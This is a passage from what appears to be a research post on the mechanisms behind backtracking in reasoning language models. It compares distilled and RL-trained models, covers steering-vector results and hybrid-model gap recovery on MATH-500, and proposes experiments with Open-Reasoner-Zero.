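Some of the learned directions respond to recognizable text. One is consistently active at "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and others respond to mathematical variables or to position numbers in the names of molecules. But steering with these directions gave inconclusive results. It had a visible effect only at more than 50 times the directions' normal activity, and the model then tended to backtrack a lot. "Wait" may have been a reaction to the disturbance, as with the random noise in the Llama experiment.

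The small size of the change also doesn't show whether the model reuses old directions. The vector b could be one the base model already uses, or a new one that takes no more parameters to store. To find out, researchers could check whether b resembles directions the base model uses, and whether removing those directions from the base model affects its behavior.

### How the two main studies fit together

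Distillation can both repurpose what a base model already represents and install new mechanisms. In the Llama experiment, the base model already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking. Distillation may therefore have built a new response to an existing representation. A hybrid model would have trouble supplying that response with a few vectors, and in Venhoff and colleagues' preprint, the hybrid recovered only 3.5% of the MATH-500 gap between the same two Llama models.

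The high recovery for RL-trained models suggests that their base models can already produce more of the behavior itself. Ward and colleagues tested only a distilled model, so their results can't confirm this. Cheng and colleagues found another possible difference between RL-trained and distilled models. Their confidence direction tracked when two RL-trained models stopped, but not when a distilled one did. Both differences could come from the particular models as much as from the type of training.

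The Llama test would be easy to repeat with Open-Reasoner-Zero and its Qwen base models. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to backtrack, a backtracking direction from the base model should cause backtracking in the RL-trained model, and a good enough vector should also cause it in the base model.

Researchers could separate the effect of the training method from that of the training text by fine-tuning a base model on traces written by the Open-Reasoner-Zero model of the same size. The new model would be distilled from a teacher that started from the same base. If a hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the new model and its base, the low figure for the R1-Distill models would come from imitating DeepSeek-R1's unfamiliar text, not from supervised fine-tuning itself. If it recovered only about 10%, the training method would be the more likely cause.
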